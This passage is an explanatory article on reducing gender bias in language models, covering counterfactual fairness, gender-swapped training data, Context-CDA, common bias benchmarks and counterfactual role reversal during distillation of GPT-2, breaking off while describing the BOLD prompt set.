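# Counterfactual prompting and counterfactual role reversal for reducing gender bias in language models

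## Gender bias in language models and the idea of a gender swap

A language model is a program that computes how likely each possible word is to come next in a text. It shows gender bias when those likelihoods, or the decisions people base on them, change with the gender of the person in the text even though gender is irrelevant to the task. Counterfactual prompting and counterfactual role reversal both address this bias with a gender swap, which rewrites a text so that its gendered words refer to another gender and leaves everything else unchanged. The original and the rewritten text form a counterfactual pair.

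### How a stereotype appears in next-word probabilities

Models such as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, written $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. To produce text, the software draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. The model learns these probabilities in training, when an algorithm passes large amounts of human writing through it and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. In this way the model learns grammar, and it also learns patterns in the writing about women, men and their jobs.

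Gupta, Dhamala and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Distilled Language Models via Counterfactual Role Reversal*, use the pair "She works as a" and "He works as a". Neither prompt contains any hint of what the person does, so a fair model should continue both in much the same way. GPT-2 tends instead to continue each with an occupation that people have historically associated with that gender. In the distribution, a stereotype of this kind is simply an inequality:

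$$P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{She works as a}) > P(\text{nurse} \mid \text{He works as a})$$

with the opposite sign for a word like "engineer". Since each drawn token becomes part of the context for the next, one such difference can carry through the rest of a paragraph.

A gender swap can also shift a model's probabilities without changing its answer. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, gave the open-weight model Qwen3-32B biographies of professors and nurses and asked for the person's profession. Swapping a biography to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which multiplies the odds by roughly 0.6. But the log-odds varied so widely between biographies, with a standard deviation of 15 to 20, that the shift hardly ever changed the answer. The flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes, was only 0.7 percentage points higher than for a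 harmless rewording. The shift is negligible for clear-cut biographies, but where the model gives even odds, it would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to about 38%.

Developers rarely use a model unchanged after this first round of training, called pretraining. They can fine-tune it by continuing to train its existing weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Some examples teach the model a task, such as biographies labeled with occupations, which teach it to predict a person's occupation. Developers use other examples, such as gender-swapped sentences, to change how the model already behaves.

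### Counterfactual fairness, for a person and for a text

The reasoning behind the swap comes from work on automated decisions about people. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to an individual if it would have been the same had that individual belonged to a different group. Let $G$ be the protected attribute (gender, say), $X$ the other observed facts about the person and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction, and write $\hat{Y}_{G:=g'}$ for the prediction that would result if $G$ had the value $g'$. The predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every outcome $y$ and every other value $g'$ that the attribute could take,

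$$P(\hat{Y}_{G:=g} = y \mid G = g, X = x) = P(\hat{Y}_{G:=g'} = y \mid G = g, X = x)$$

Both sides of the equation describe the same person, with gender $g$ and features $x$. The left side keeps the person's gender as $g$, and the right side changes it to $g'$. Each prediction must be equally likely in both cases.

The subscript $G:=g'$ stands for an intervention in a causal model, which is a set of equations describing how each fact about a person arises from other facts and from unobserved background factors. To compute the counterfactual, one first infers the person's background factors from what is known about her, then replaces the equation for gender with the new value, and finally recomputes everything that depends on gender. If gender influenced her schooling or employment, these change too, so the counterfactual man may have quite a different CV.

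Leaving the attribute out does not meet this standard, as Kusner and colleagues show with an insurance example. Suppose aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Suppose also that members of one racial group like red cars more than others do, but drive no more aggressively. An insurer that sets prices by car colour without using race overcharges that group. In a linear version of the example, including race alongside colour in the calculation removes the unfairness.

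Nobody has such equations for the contents of a web comment or a biography. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, put word substitution in their place. Their case was a classifier that scores comments for toxicity. It rated "Some people are gay" 98% likely to be toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. Write $\Phi(x)$ for the set of texts that one obtains from $x$ by exchanging identity words. A classifier $f$ is then fair in their sense if

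$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every text } x \text{ and every } x' \in \Phi(x)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the difference one is prepared to tolerate. The definition needs no theory of how gender shapes a life, and anyone with a word list can check it. It also covers much less. The substitution changes the words that name a group and leaves in place everything else that gender may have influenced.

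In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) distinguish between the occupation a classifier would predict if a biography used the other gender's pronouns, which can be tested, and the one it would predict if the person were of the other gender. The two predictions could differ because much else in the biography might change with the person's gender. When they swapped the gender words, with first names removed, 4.6% to 12.2% of predictions changed, depending on the type of classifier. In principle, one would expect no changes, because a man and a woman with identical biographies presumably have the same job.

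Some prompts that differ only in an identity word should not get equal treatment, because that word affects the right answer. For open-ended writing, equal treatment also needs a looser definition, since two good answers may have almost no sentences in common. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, therefore require only that the conclusions, recommendations, assumptions and tone of the responses have a similar distribution under both prompts, while names and pronouns may differ. This property, which they call counterfactual invariance, is closer to what a user cares about than a matching score, but considerably harder to measure.

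### Three uses of a swap

A researcher can use a gender swap to measure bias without changing the model. The researcher gives the model both the original and the swapped text and measures the difference between the outputs. Yang and colleagues' test with professors and nurses is an example.

A developer can use gender swaps to train a language model. Gupta and colleagues take a sentence such as "She is a mother of two kids and works as a software engineer" and use a list of paired words to create a matching sentence about a father. Training on both versions changes the model's weights, so the effect remains whatever prompt a user types later.

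People who cannot change a model's weights can still steer it by using a gender swap in the prompt. For example, they might put a sentence about a man who becomes a dental hygienist before the actual request, hoping to make the model's next-word probabilities less stereotyped. The sentence affects the model only while it stays in the context.

The literature uses "counterfactual prompting" both for measuring a model's bias and for steering the model. A finding that it had little effect could therefore be good if the purpose was to measure how much gender changes the model's output, or bad if the purpose was to reduce bias. Training can also make test results misleading, because a model trained on swaps of certain words may do well on a test with those same words without improving on others. Garg and colleagues guarded against this by keeping 12 of their 47 single-word identity terms out of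 training and testing on them separately.

### The tests that recur

Four tests are common in research on these methods. Two of them compare sentences and were first used mainly on masked models such as BERT, which predict a hidden word from the text on both sides of it.

StereoSet, by Nadeem, Bethke and Reddy (2020), contains items like "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", with a stereotyped word (soft), an anti-stereotyped one (determined) and a senseless one (fish) to fill the blank. The stereotype score is the percentage of items in which the model gives the stereotyped word a higher probability than the anti-stereotyped one. The ideal score is 50, but random guessing also yields 50, so a separate language modeling score measures how often the model rates a sensible word as more likely than the senseless one.

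CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), consists of 1,508 sentence pairs that differ only in the words for a group. In one pair, for example, the sentences say that a discovery would not be expected from a "female" or a "male" astrophysicist. The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, and the ideal is again 50. On the 262 pairs about gender, three widely used models scored between 57.3 and 64.9. With so few pairs, the standard error is about 3 points, so a drop from 58 to 55 is very weak evidence that a method reduces bias.

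Both tests have drawn heavy criticism. Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, examined samples of 100 items from each dataset for flaws, from spelling mistakes to pairs that express no stereotype. They judged 3% of the CrowS-Pairs sample sound, along with 6% of StereoSet's fill-in items and none of its items in which a whole sentence follows another. One CrowS-Pairs item reads "Vince was poor / rich so he had very little money", and a model that favours "poor" is only picking the version that makes sense. Nangia and colleagues had reported that annotators accepted 80% of their examples as valid, against 62% for StereoSet, but those annotators checked only whether a stereotype was present and whether the two sentences differed just in the group mentioned.

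If StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measured the same thing, they should rank models similarly. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, compared the two tests' gender scores for several models, some of them already debiased, and found a rank correlation of 0.325, too weak to distinguish from chance. Repairing or removing faulty items raised it to 0.447. It reached 0.667 when they also balanced the kinds of stereotype in the two datasets, because StereoSet had focused more on personality traits and CrowS-Pairs more on behaviour, such as who washes the dishes. The scores therefore contain some information, but improvement on only one of these tests is weak evidence that a model has become less biased. Researchers still use them. *RobustDebias* (2026), for example, acknowledges the flaws of CrowS-Pairs but keeps it because it is so widely used.

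BBQ, by Parrish, Chen and colleagues (2021), tests for bias in question answering. One item describes a girl and a boy who stay behind after a maths class, and asks who is bad at maths. With no further information, the correct answer is "unknown". A second version adds that the boy found the class too easy and the girl was afraid of failing, or the reverse, which makes one of them the correct answer. The bias score runs from −100% to 100% and reflects how far the answers other than "unknown" follow the stereotype. For ambiguous items it also shrinks as accuracy rises, because a biased answer does more harm the more often it occurs. For most of the models tested, accuracy on the gender items with full information was over 5 points higher when the correct answer fitted the stereotype. Parrish and colleagues warn that a score near zero does not prove a model unbiased, since each category rests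 on a small set of templates about stereotypes in the United States.

Bias in Bios, the dataset of De-Arteaga and colleagues, holds 397,340 online biographies from 28 occupations. A classifier has to predict the occupation from the text after the first sentence, which names it. The measure of bias is the gap in true positive rates: among people who really have occupation $y$, the share of women whom the classifier recognises minus the share of men,

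$$\text{Gap}_y = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{female}, Y = y) - P(\hat{Y} = y \mid \text{male}, Y = y)$$

One simple classifier correctly identified 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those the classifier correctly identified. A recruiter who used it to search for surgeons would therefore see a smaller share of women than the field actually has.

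### Associations, fairness and accuracy

StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs measure associations inside the language model. The gap in Bias in Bios measures downstream fairness, meaning how equally the model treats groups when it performs a practical task. Downstream accuracy is how often the model performs that task correctly across all people. A method can improve one of these measures while leaving the others unchanged or making them worse.

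Parrish and colleagues point out that biased associations do not by themselves show that a model's decisions will be biased. The half-unit shift, for example, almost never turned a professor into a nurse. Decisions can also be biased without biased associations, because fine-tuning data can introduce bias. Nadeem and colleagues note that this is hard to separate from bias learned in pretraining. Reducing bias in generated text does not guarantee fairer decisions either. Gupta and colleagues made the text that GPT-2 generates much more even between the genders, but the resulting models were no fairer at classifying biographies.

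A smaller gender gap does not always mean better accuracy. Lowering the recognition rate for male surgeons from 71% to 54.5% would close the gap without improving recognition of female surgeons. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) explains that BBQ includes questions with a definite answer because a model that always answers "unknown" would look unbiased on the ambiguous ones. Still, greater fairness need not reduce accuracy. When De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles from the biographies, the gaps between women and men narrowed and overall accuracy stayed about the same, although large gaps remained in some occupations.

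## Adding gender-swapped sentences to the training data

Counterfactual data augmentation (CDA) adds gender-swapped copies of sentences to a model's training data. Suppose a corpus has 80 sentences in which an engineer is "he" and 20 in which an engineer is "she". The swapped copies add 20 sentences with "he" and 80 with "she", for a total of 100 each. A model can then no longer learn that engineers are usually men, at least from these sentences.

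Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*, gave the method its name. Let $D$ be a dataset of texts $x$ with correct answers $y$, and let $c$ be the swap. The augmented dataset is

$$D \cup \{(c(x), y) : (x, y) \in D\}$$

The swapped text keeps the original label $y$, because the label should not depend on gender. Training a language model requires no separate labels, because the targets are the next words in each sentence.

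### Swapping one sentence

The developer starts with a list of word pairs such as he and she, father and mother, or actor and actress. Lu and colleagues used 124 pairs. A program then replaces each listed word in a sentence with its partner.

In the sentence "Laura became an engineer, and her mother was proud of her," the program changes "mother" to "father". It leaves "engineer" unchanged because the list excludes words that the method should detach from gender. The first "her" is possessive and must become "his", while the second is an object and must become "him". The list alone is not enough to choose between them, so Lu and colleagues also use part-of-speech tags, which label each word's grammatical role. The result is "Laura became an engineer, and his father was proud of him", which is grammatical but still contains a woman's name.

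Lu and colleagues don't swap a gendered word that refers to a named person, because doing so would produce a king called Elizabeth. In the example, this rule changes only "mother" and keeps both instances of "her", so the engineer is a woman in both copies. Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues (2019), in *It's All in the Name*, object that the rule can strengthen a stereotype. If a text calls Tom a successful executive and refers to him as "he", the copy does the same, and the model trains on "he" with "executive" twice.

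Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution*, replace names with codes, as in "E1 became an engineer, and his father was proud of him." This fixes the mismatch between name and pronoun, but it doesn't address the associations carried by real names, which appear in the texts people later feed to the model.

Hall Maudslay and colleagues swap names too, so that Laura might become Anthony. They took the 2,500 most frequent names of each gender from US Social Security records and paired them by how often each name occurs and how strongly it leans to one gender. If the pairing ignored frequency, the common name James might always become the rare name Sybil, which would then occur mostly in passages originally written about men and become a new marker for them. If it ignored gender leaning, Taylor might become John, and the men called Taylor would still be men after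 the swap. Results on *Counter-GAP* (2023), a later dataset of 4,008 passages with ambiguous pronouns, also favoured name-based augmentation.

### The first results

Zhao et al. and Lu et al. developed the method independently in 2018, and both tested it on coreference resolution, the task of working out which words in a text refer to the same person. Zhao et al. found that over 80% of the people referred to by gendered pronouns in a standard training corpus are male. They wrote test sentences in which a pronoun refers to one of two people identified by occupation, and compared sentences that fit gender stereotypes about those occupations with sentences that go against them.

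A neural system scored 74.9 on the stereotypical sentences and 47.7 on the others. These are F1 scores, which account for both missed and false links and have a maximum of 100. Zhao and colleagues then retrained the system on original and swapped text with names replaced by codes. They also replaced its word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, with a version from which other researchers had removed gender associations. The scores changed to 62.4 and 60.3. This reduced the gap from 27.2 points to 2.1, but the system lost about as much on the stereotypical sentences as it gained on the others. On ordinary text, its score fell only from 67.2 to 66.5. In a separate comparison on development data, swapping without the new embeddings cut the gap from 21.3 points to 5.9.

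Lu and colleagues reduced their own measure of occupational bias in a coreference system by 66% with no loss of accuracy. They also trained a small language model and checked its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text of $N$ tokens:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 84 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 84 equally likely tokens. Training with the grammatical rules and the exception for names raised perplexity from 83.4 to 84.0 and cut bias by 46%. A cruder swap, which ignored both, raised it to 83.6 and cut bias by 85%. The 85% figure overstates how well the crude swap works, because the sentences in the bias test were altered in exactly the same way.

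### Training on one copy or on both

A developer can also train on the swapped copy alone. Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, as extra training for models that had already learned from the original text. Bias scores changed more than with both copies, but sometimes the change went too far and the model linked occupations with the opposite gender. This can happen with the engineer sentences, for example, because their swapped copy has 80 women and 20 men.

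For their main results, Webster and colleagues therefore trained from scratch on both copies. In the largest version of BERT, the correlation between the model's tendency to link "she" to an occupation and the actual share of women in it fell from 0.37 to 0.25. On a test of sentence similarity, a comparable correlation fell from 0.56 to 0.06, though results varied widely between runs. Accuracy hardly changed on any task. Bias in Bios showed no improvement, however. The slope relating the gap between women and men to an occupation's gender balance went from 0.29 to 0.32, a difference within the variation between runs.

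The gains were also concentrated on the words in the list. Webster and colleagues counted how many of the model's completions per sentence template depended significantly on gender. The count dropped from 1.0 to 0.1 for phrases such as "the poetess", whose nouns came from the list, but only from 3.4 to 3.1 for first names, which the list lacked. In another experiment, they replaced names beginning with A to M with names of randomly chosen gender. The count fell from 3.9 to 1.2 for those names and from 2.5 to 2.0 for the untouched names from N to Z. So some of the effect spreads to words outside the list, but much less than a developer would want.

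Keeping both copies doubles the amount of text and makes its statistics unnatural. For example, nearly every word then occurs an even number of times. Hall Maudslay and colleagues instead proposed counterfactual data substitution, in which a program replaces each document by its swapped version with probability 0.5. The engineer sentences would then split about 50-50 between male and female, with no duplicates. The program swaps whole documents so that each person's gender stays the same throughout.

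They tested this on word embeddings. Substitution usually gave lower bias scores than duplication, but many of the differences were not significant. Swapping names had a clearer effect, reducing the tendency of stereotyped words to cluster by gender by an average of 49%. Earlier methods had left this clustering largely intact. But a classifier trained on the Wikipedia embeddings could still tell in 88.9% of cases whether a word had originally leaned male or female.

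### Languages with grammatical gender

English marks gender on few words, but in Spanish, articles and most adjectives have to agree with the noun's gender, and in Hebrew verbs do too. Making "el ingeniero experto" (the skilled engineer) feminine means changing all three words, to "la ingeniera experta". A program that swaps only the noun produces the ungrammatical "el ingeniera experto".

Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology*, solve this in four steps. Their program parses the sentence, changes the gender of one noun, infers which other words must change with it, and then generates the new word forms. The third step uses a probability model over the grammatical tags $m_i$ of the words, such as "feminine singular":

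$$P(m_1, \dots, m_n) \propto \prod_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i(m_i) \prod_{i \sim j} \psi_{ij}(m_i, m_j)$$

Here $n$ is the number of words, and the second product runs over every pair of grammatically linked words $i$ and $j$. The factor $\psi_{ij}$ depends on the type of link and the two words' parts of speech. It is large when their tags agree, such as those of a feminine adjective and a feminine noun. The factor $\phi_i$ is larger for a word's original tag, so that the program avoids unnecessary changes.

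The program chose the right form for 90% of the words in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew, not counting the nouns the researchers changed themselves. It has trouble with phrases like "un ingeniero y escritor" (an engineer and writer), because it does not link two nouns that describe the same person. Training language models on the augmented text reduced stereotyping in all four languages tested, by a factor of 2.5 on average (from 1.2 in Italian to 5.0 in Spanish).

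Zmigrod and colleagues also trained a Spanish model on text in which only the nouns had changed gender. That model assigned a higher probability to the ungrammatical "El ingeniera bueno" (log-likelihood −27.1) than to the correct masculine phrase (−27.8) or the correct feminine one (−31.6).

### What blind swapping does to a text

Swaps in English also go wrong, because a word list ignores meaning. Tokpo and Calders (2023), in *Model-based Counterfactual Generator for Gender Bias Mitigation*, ran the name-swapping program of Hall Maudslay and colleagues on Bias in Bios. The program changed a woman with a degree in accountancy into a man with "his Spinster and Mistresses of Accountancy", since the list pairs "bachelor" with "spinster" and "master" with "mistress". In another biography, it changed Laura to Anthony but left "teaching herself" as it was, because the list lacked "herself".

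Other swaps are grammatical but false. Words like "uterus" and "breastfeed" have no male counterpart, so swapping turns a sentence about a mother breastfeeding into one about a father breastfeeding. Hall Maudslay and colleagues point out a subtler problem with pairing "manager" and "manageress". "Manager" is now neutral, so treating it as the male word teaches the model the older, male meaning again.

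Such sentences can harm the model because training makes everything in the text more probable, including mistakes. Tokpo and Calders used a small GPT-2 to measure how natural the biographies were before and after swapping. Perplexity rose from 56.6 to 72.8 when the program left names alone, and to 59.8 when it swapped them too. To fix this, they trained a model to do the swapping. For its training examples, they used one model to mark implausible words in the program's output and another to replace them. The trained model's output was barely more fluent than swapping with names on the biographies (59.7 against 59.8), but much more fluent on a set of web comments (92.8 against 109.5).

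A developer could also fine-tune the model on gender-neutral sentences instead of gender-reversed ones. Chen, Binnewies and Stantic (2025) report in *Prompts De-Biasing Augmentation to Mitigate Gender Stereotypes in Large Language Models* that this reduced stereotypes more.

### Context-CDA

Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, also use a model to improve the swapped text, but they have it add material. They argue that swapped sentences alone differ too much from the text a language model was pretrained on, so fine-tuning on many of them shifts the model's word probabilities away from normal language. Their method, Context-CDA, starts with ordinary word swapping in a corpus of news commentary. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), then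 rephrases each swapped sentence with more context.

The next step removes sentences that the smaller model, the one due for debiasing, finds hard to interpret. For each sentence, the larger model generates several rephrasings. A program groups those that mean the same, counting two as equivalent if each logically implies the other. The semantic entropy of the sentence $\tilde{x}$ is then

$$SE(\tilde{x}) \approx -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p(C_k \mid \tilde{x})$$

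where $K$ is the number of rephrasings and $p(C_k \mid \tilde{x})$ is the total probability of the group to which rephrasing $k$ belongs. If all of them mean the same thing, the entropy is 0. If they fall evenly into four groups with different meanings, it is $\log 4$, or about 1.39. Ordinary entropy over word sequences would also count differences in wording, which do not matter here.

Parihar and colleagues discard the 30% of sentences with the highest entropy and fine-tune the smaller model on the rest. They chose 30% after comparing it with 20% and 40% on StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, which they also use for their main results. This probably makes those results slightly better than they would be on fresh data. For BERT's stereotype score, 30% was not clearly the best choice.

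The table gives their scores for BERT and GPT-2. StereoSet's combined score is the language modeling score times $\min(s, 100 - s)/50$, where $s$ is the stereotype score. A model that always prefers sensible words and shows no stereotype would get 100.

| Model | Training | Stereotype score (ideal 50) | Language modeling score | Combined score | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | No debiasing | 59.95 | 79.87 | 63.96 | 58.01 |
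| BERT | CDA | 58.55 | 68.41 | 56.71 | 54.96 |
| BERT | Context-CDA | 57.75 | 78.67 | 66.48 | 53.43 |
| GPT-2 | No debiasing | 63.17 | 77.46 | 57.04 | 51.52 |
| GPT-2 | CDA | 57.34 | 69.61 | 59.39 | 50.01 |
| GPT-2 | Context-CDA | 56.13 | 75.25 | 66.01 | 50.76 |

Context-CDA's main advantage over plain CDA is in language modeling. Plain CDA lowered BERT's language modeling score by 11.5 points and GPT-2's by almost 8, while Context-CDA lowered them by 1.2 and 2.2. Its advantage in bias is much smaller. The stereotype score is only about one point better than with plain CDA in both models, and BERT still scores the stereotypical option higher in nearly 58% of cases. On CrowS-Pairs, the differences between the two methods are too small to be meaningful with only 262 gender pairs, and plain CDA brings GPT-2 slightly closer to the ideal score of 50.

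Parihar and colleagues also list scores for other debiasing methods. INLP, which removes gender information from a model's internal representations, brought BERT's stereotype score to 49.16. But BERT's language modeling score was then 50.25, which means it chose between sensible and senseless words almost at random. Self-Debias, which changes the probabilities only while the model is generating text, had a higher combined score than Context-CDA on both BERT (68.47) and GPT-2 (73.18). The GPT-2 comparison is doubtful because the language modeling score with Self-Debias is ten points above that of the unmodified model, which suggests that the figures come from different test set-ups.

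Parihar and colleagues plot the scores for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, over the course of training but do not tabulate them. The stereotype score declined for the first 25 passes through the data and then levelled off. They report better language modeling than with CDA and comparable or better bias reduction. They did not test this model on any practical task.

They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 further for such tasks and again present the results as plots. On Bias in Bios, both models predicted occupations as fairly for women and men with Context-CDA as with plain CDA, so the richer sentences did not improve fairness further. On three tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests, Context-CDA gave higher accuracy than CDA at judging whether a sentence answers a question. Its accuracy was equal or slightly higher at judging whether one sentence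 follows from another and whether a film review is positive.

The entropy filter checks whether a sentence is clear, but a clear sentence can still contain a stereotype. If the larger model adds a cliché about male nurses while filling in the context, nothing in the procedure would remove it. Parihar and colleagues suggest human checks as future work.

All the models they debiased are small by current standards. The usual versions of BERT and GPT-2, from 2018 and 2019, have a little over 100 million parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B has about ten times as many. Qwen3-32B, which Yang and colleagues tested on professors and nurses, has 32 billion, and the largest open-weight models have around a trillion. Context-CDA also needs a larger model to write sentences for a smaller one, so it isn't an option for a developer whose model is already among the largest.

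## Counterfactual role reversal in training a smaller GPT-2

In May 2022, Gupta and colleagues published a method that applies the gender swap while a small language model learns from a larger one. They swap gendered words in the training text using a word list, as earlier researchers had, and also use the swap to correct the predictions that the larger model passes on. The larger model is GPT-2 small, with 124 million parameters, and the smaller one is a distilled version of it. Both models are now dated, but the experiment is still worth studying because it separates two ways bias enters a model during training and checks whether fairer text also meant fairer results on other tests.

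### Knowledge distillation

Large models are slow and expensive to run, so developers often train a small model to imitate a large one. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) called this distillation in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The large model is called the teacher and the small one the student.

The student learns from all the probabilities the teacher model assigns, including those for wrong answers. In an example from Hinton and colleagues, an image classifier shown a photograph of a BMW may assign a very low probability to "garbage truck", but a far higher one than to "carrot". The correct label alone doesn't show which things resemble each other. In their test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a small one made 146. When they also trained the small network to match the large one's probabilities, it made 74.

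A language model makes this kind of prediction at every token. After "She works as a", the training text supplies one next word, while the teacher model supplies a probability for every word in its vocabulary. The student learns faster from these probabilities, but it also learns the teacher's stereotypes.

Gupta and colleagues write the quantity that training minimises, called the loss, as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_t \Big[\text{CE}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}),\, x_t\big) + \text{KL}\big(P_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, P_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

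where $\theta$ stands for the student's weights. The cross-entropy, CE, is $-\log P_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$. It is small when the student gives a high probability to the word that really came next. The KL divergence measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher model's:

$$\text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v} P(v) \log \frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two distributions are identical. In the experiments, both terms had a weight of 0.5. Gupta and colleagues also used a temperature of 2, meaning they divided the models' scores by 2 before converting them to probabilities. This flattens the distributions, so unlikely tokens count for more.

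The training recipe came from Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019), in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*. Their student model had 40% fewer parameters than BERT, ran 60% faster and kept 97% of its GLUE score. They initialized the student from every second layer of the teacher model instead of from random weights. Removing the loss term for matching the teacher model's probabilities lowered the GLUE score by 2.96 points, while removing the term for predicting the real words lowered it by only 0.31. At least for BERT, the teacher model's predictions mattered much more than the text itself, so they are an obvious place to look for inherited bias.

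Gupta and colleagues reduced GPT-2 small from 12 layers to 6 in the same way and trained the student on 10% of OpenWebText, a public reproduction of the web pages used to train GPT-2. They left out the third term in Sanh and colleagues' loss, which aligned the student's internal representations with the teacher's, because they could correct biased probabilities but saw no good way to correct biased representations.

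### Does distillation make bias worse?

In Gupta and colleagues' test, described below, the distilled models were more biased than GPT-2 small. Other evidence is mixed. The model card for *DistilGPT2*, Hugging Face's distilled GPT-2, which still has about two million downloads a month, cites one study that found more gender and race bias in distilled versions of BERT and a related model. It also cites a study that found less bias and toxicity in distilled versions of GPT-2.

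*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) reports that newer models distilled from a reasoning model had a stereotyping rate of 10.50% on harmless prompts, compared with 4.91% for instruction-tuned models. Part of that difference may come from the reasoning style that the distilled models copied, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of distillation.

Gupta and colleagues correct bias during distillation, instead of first removing it from the teacher model and then distilling as usual. Debiasing the teacher alone may not be enough, because *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?* (2025) suggests that a student model can amplify whatever bias remains in a partly debiased teacher.

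### How each part of the loss passes on a stereotype

Suppose the vocabulary contains only the words "nurse", "engineer" and "teacher". The teacher model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 after "She works as a", and 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 after "He works as a".

Now take a student that gives 0.35, 0.35 and 0.3 after either pronoun. It treats women and men alike, and the KL term penalises it for that. After "She", the penalty is

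$$0.35 \log\frac{0.35}{0.6} + 0.35 \log\frac{0.35}{0.1} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.3} \approx 0.25$$

The student can reduce this term to zero only by copying the stereotype. The cross-entropy term also encourages the stereotype if "nurse" usually follows "She works as a" in the training text.

Gupta and colleagues therefore make two changes. They blend the teacher model's predictions for the original text with its predictions for the swapped text, which corrects the KL term but doesn't change the cross-entropy term. They also add the swapped text to the training set. This affects both terms, because the student must also predict the real words of the swapped text and match the teacher model's predictions for it. But without blending, the teacher model's predictions for the swapped text are as stereotyped as those for the original.

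### Four ways to blend two predictions

The teacher model processes both the original text and its swapped copy. Since a word and its replacement may split into different numbers of tokens, the swapping program works on the tokens directly and tracks which positions correspond.

Let $z_t$ be the teacher model's log-probabilities at position $t$ of the original text and $z'_s$ those at the corresponding position $s$ of the swapped text. Gupta and colleagues tried four rules for combining them, and after each one they rescaled the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the three-word example, the student's targets after "She works as a" become:

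| Rule | Combined score | nurse | engineer | teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No blending | $z_t$ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| max | $\max(z_t, z'_s)$ | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| mean | $(z_t + z'_s)/2$ | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| expMean | $\log\big((e^{z_t} + e^{z'_s})/2\big)$ | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| swap | $z'_s$ | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The max rule takes the higher of the two probabilities for each word. This gives 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 1.5, so dividing by 1.5 gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The rule favours words that are likely for at least one gender.

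The mean rule averages the logarithms, which is the same as multiplying the two probabilities and taking the square root. Before rescaling, "nurse" and "engineer" each get $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.1} \approx 0.245$ and "teacher" gets 0.3. "Teacher" becomes the most probable word because this rule favours words that are fairly likely for both genders.

The expMean rule is the ordinary average of the two probabilities. Hinton and colleagues had already suggested arithmetic and geometric averages for distilling several models into one. Here the averages combine one model's predictions for two texts.

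With max, mean or expMean, the targets are the same after "He" and "She". The swap rule exchanges the two sets of targets, so "engineer" gets 0.6 after "She" and "nurse" gets 0.6 after "He". On its own, this would teach the student the opposite stereotype, so it can help only by offsetting biased training text.

As a rough illustration of how that could work, suppose the training text is as imbalanced as the teacher model, and the student ends up halfway between the text and the blended targets. With expMean, "nurse" would get $(0.6 + 0.35)/2 = 0.475$ after "She" and $(0.1 + 0.35)/2 = 0.225$ after "He", so half of the original difference would remain. With swap, "nurse" would get 0.35 after both.

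Gupta and colleagues note that blending also corrects predictions only for words that come after a gendered word. In "The nurse said she was tired", the text before "she" is the same in the original and the swapped version, so the teacher model makes the same prediction for both and blending changes nothing. The student still learns that "she" is likely after "The nurse said". Adding "The nurse said he was tired" to the training text corrects this directly.

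The rules could have a side effect on pronouns. The teacher model probably gives "her" a higher probability than "his" after "She picked up", and the reverse after "He picked up". Gupta and colleagues describe no exception for such words, so a blended target would make "his" far too likely in a sentence about a woman.

### Measuring gender in generated text

Gupta and colleagues tested the students with prompts from *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021), a dataset of sentence openings from English Wikipedia. *BOLD* has 10,195 prompts about professions, in 18 groups such as engineering, nursing and dance. Each prompt ends at the profession or slightly after it, as in "A flight nurse is a registered" and "An animator is an artist who". The student continues the text, and a program checks whether the continuation is about a man or a woman.

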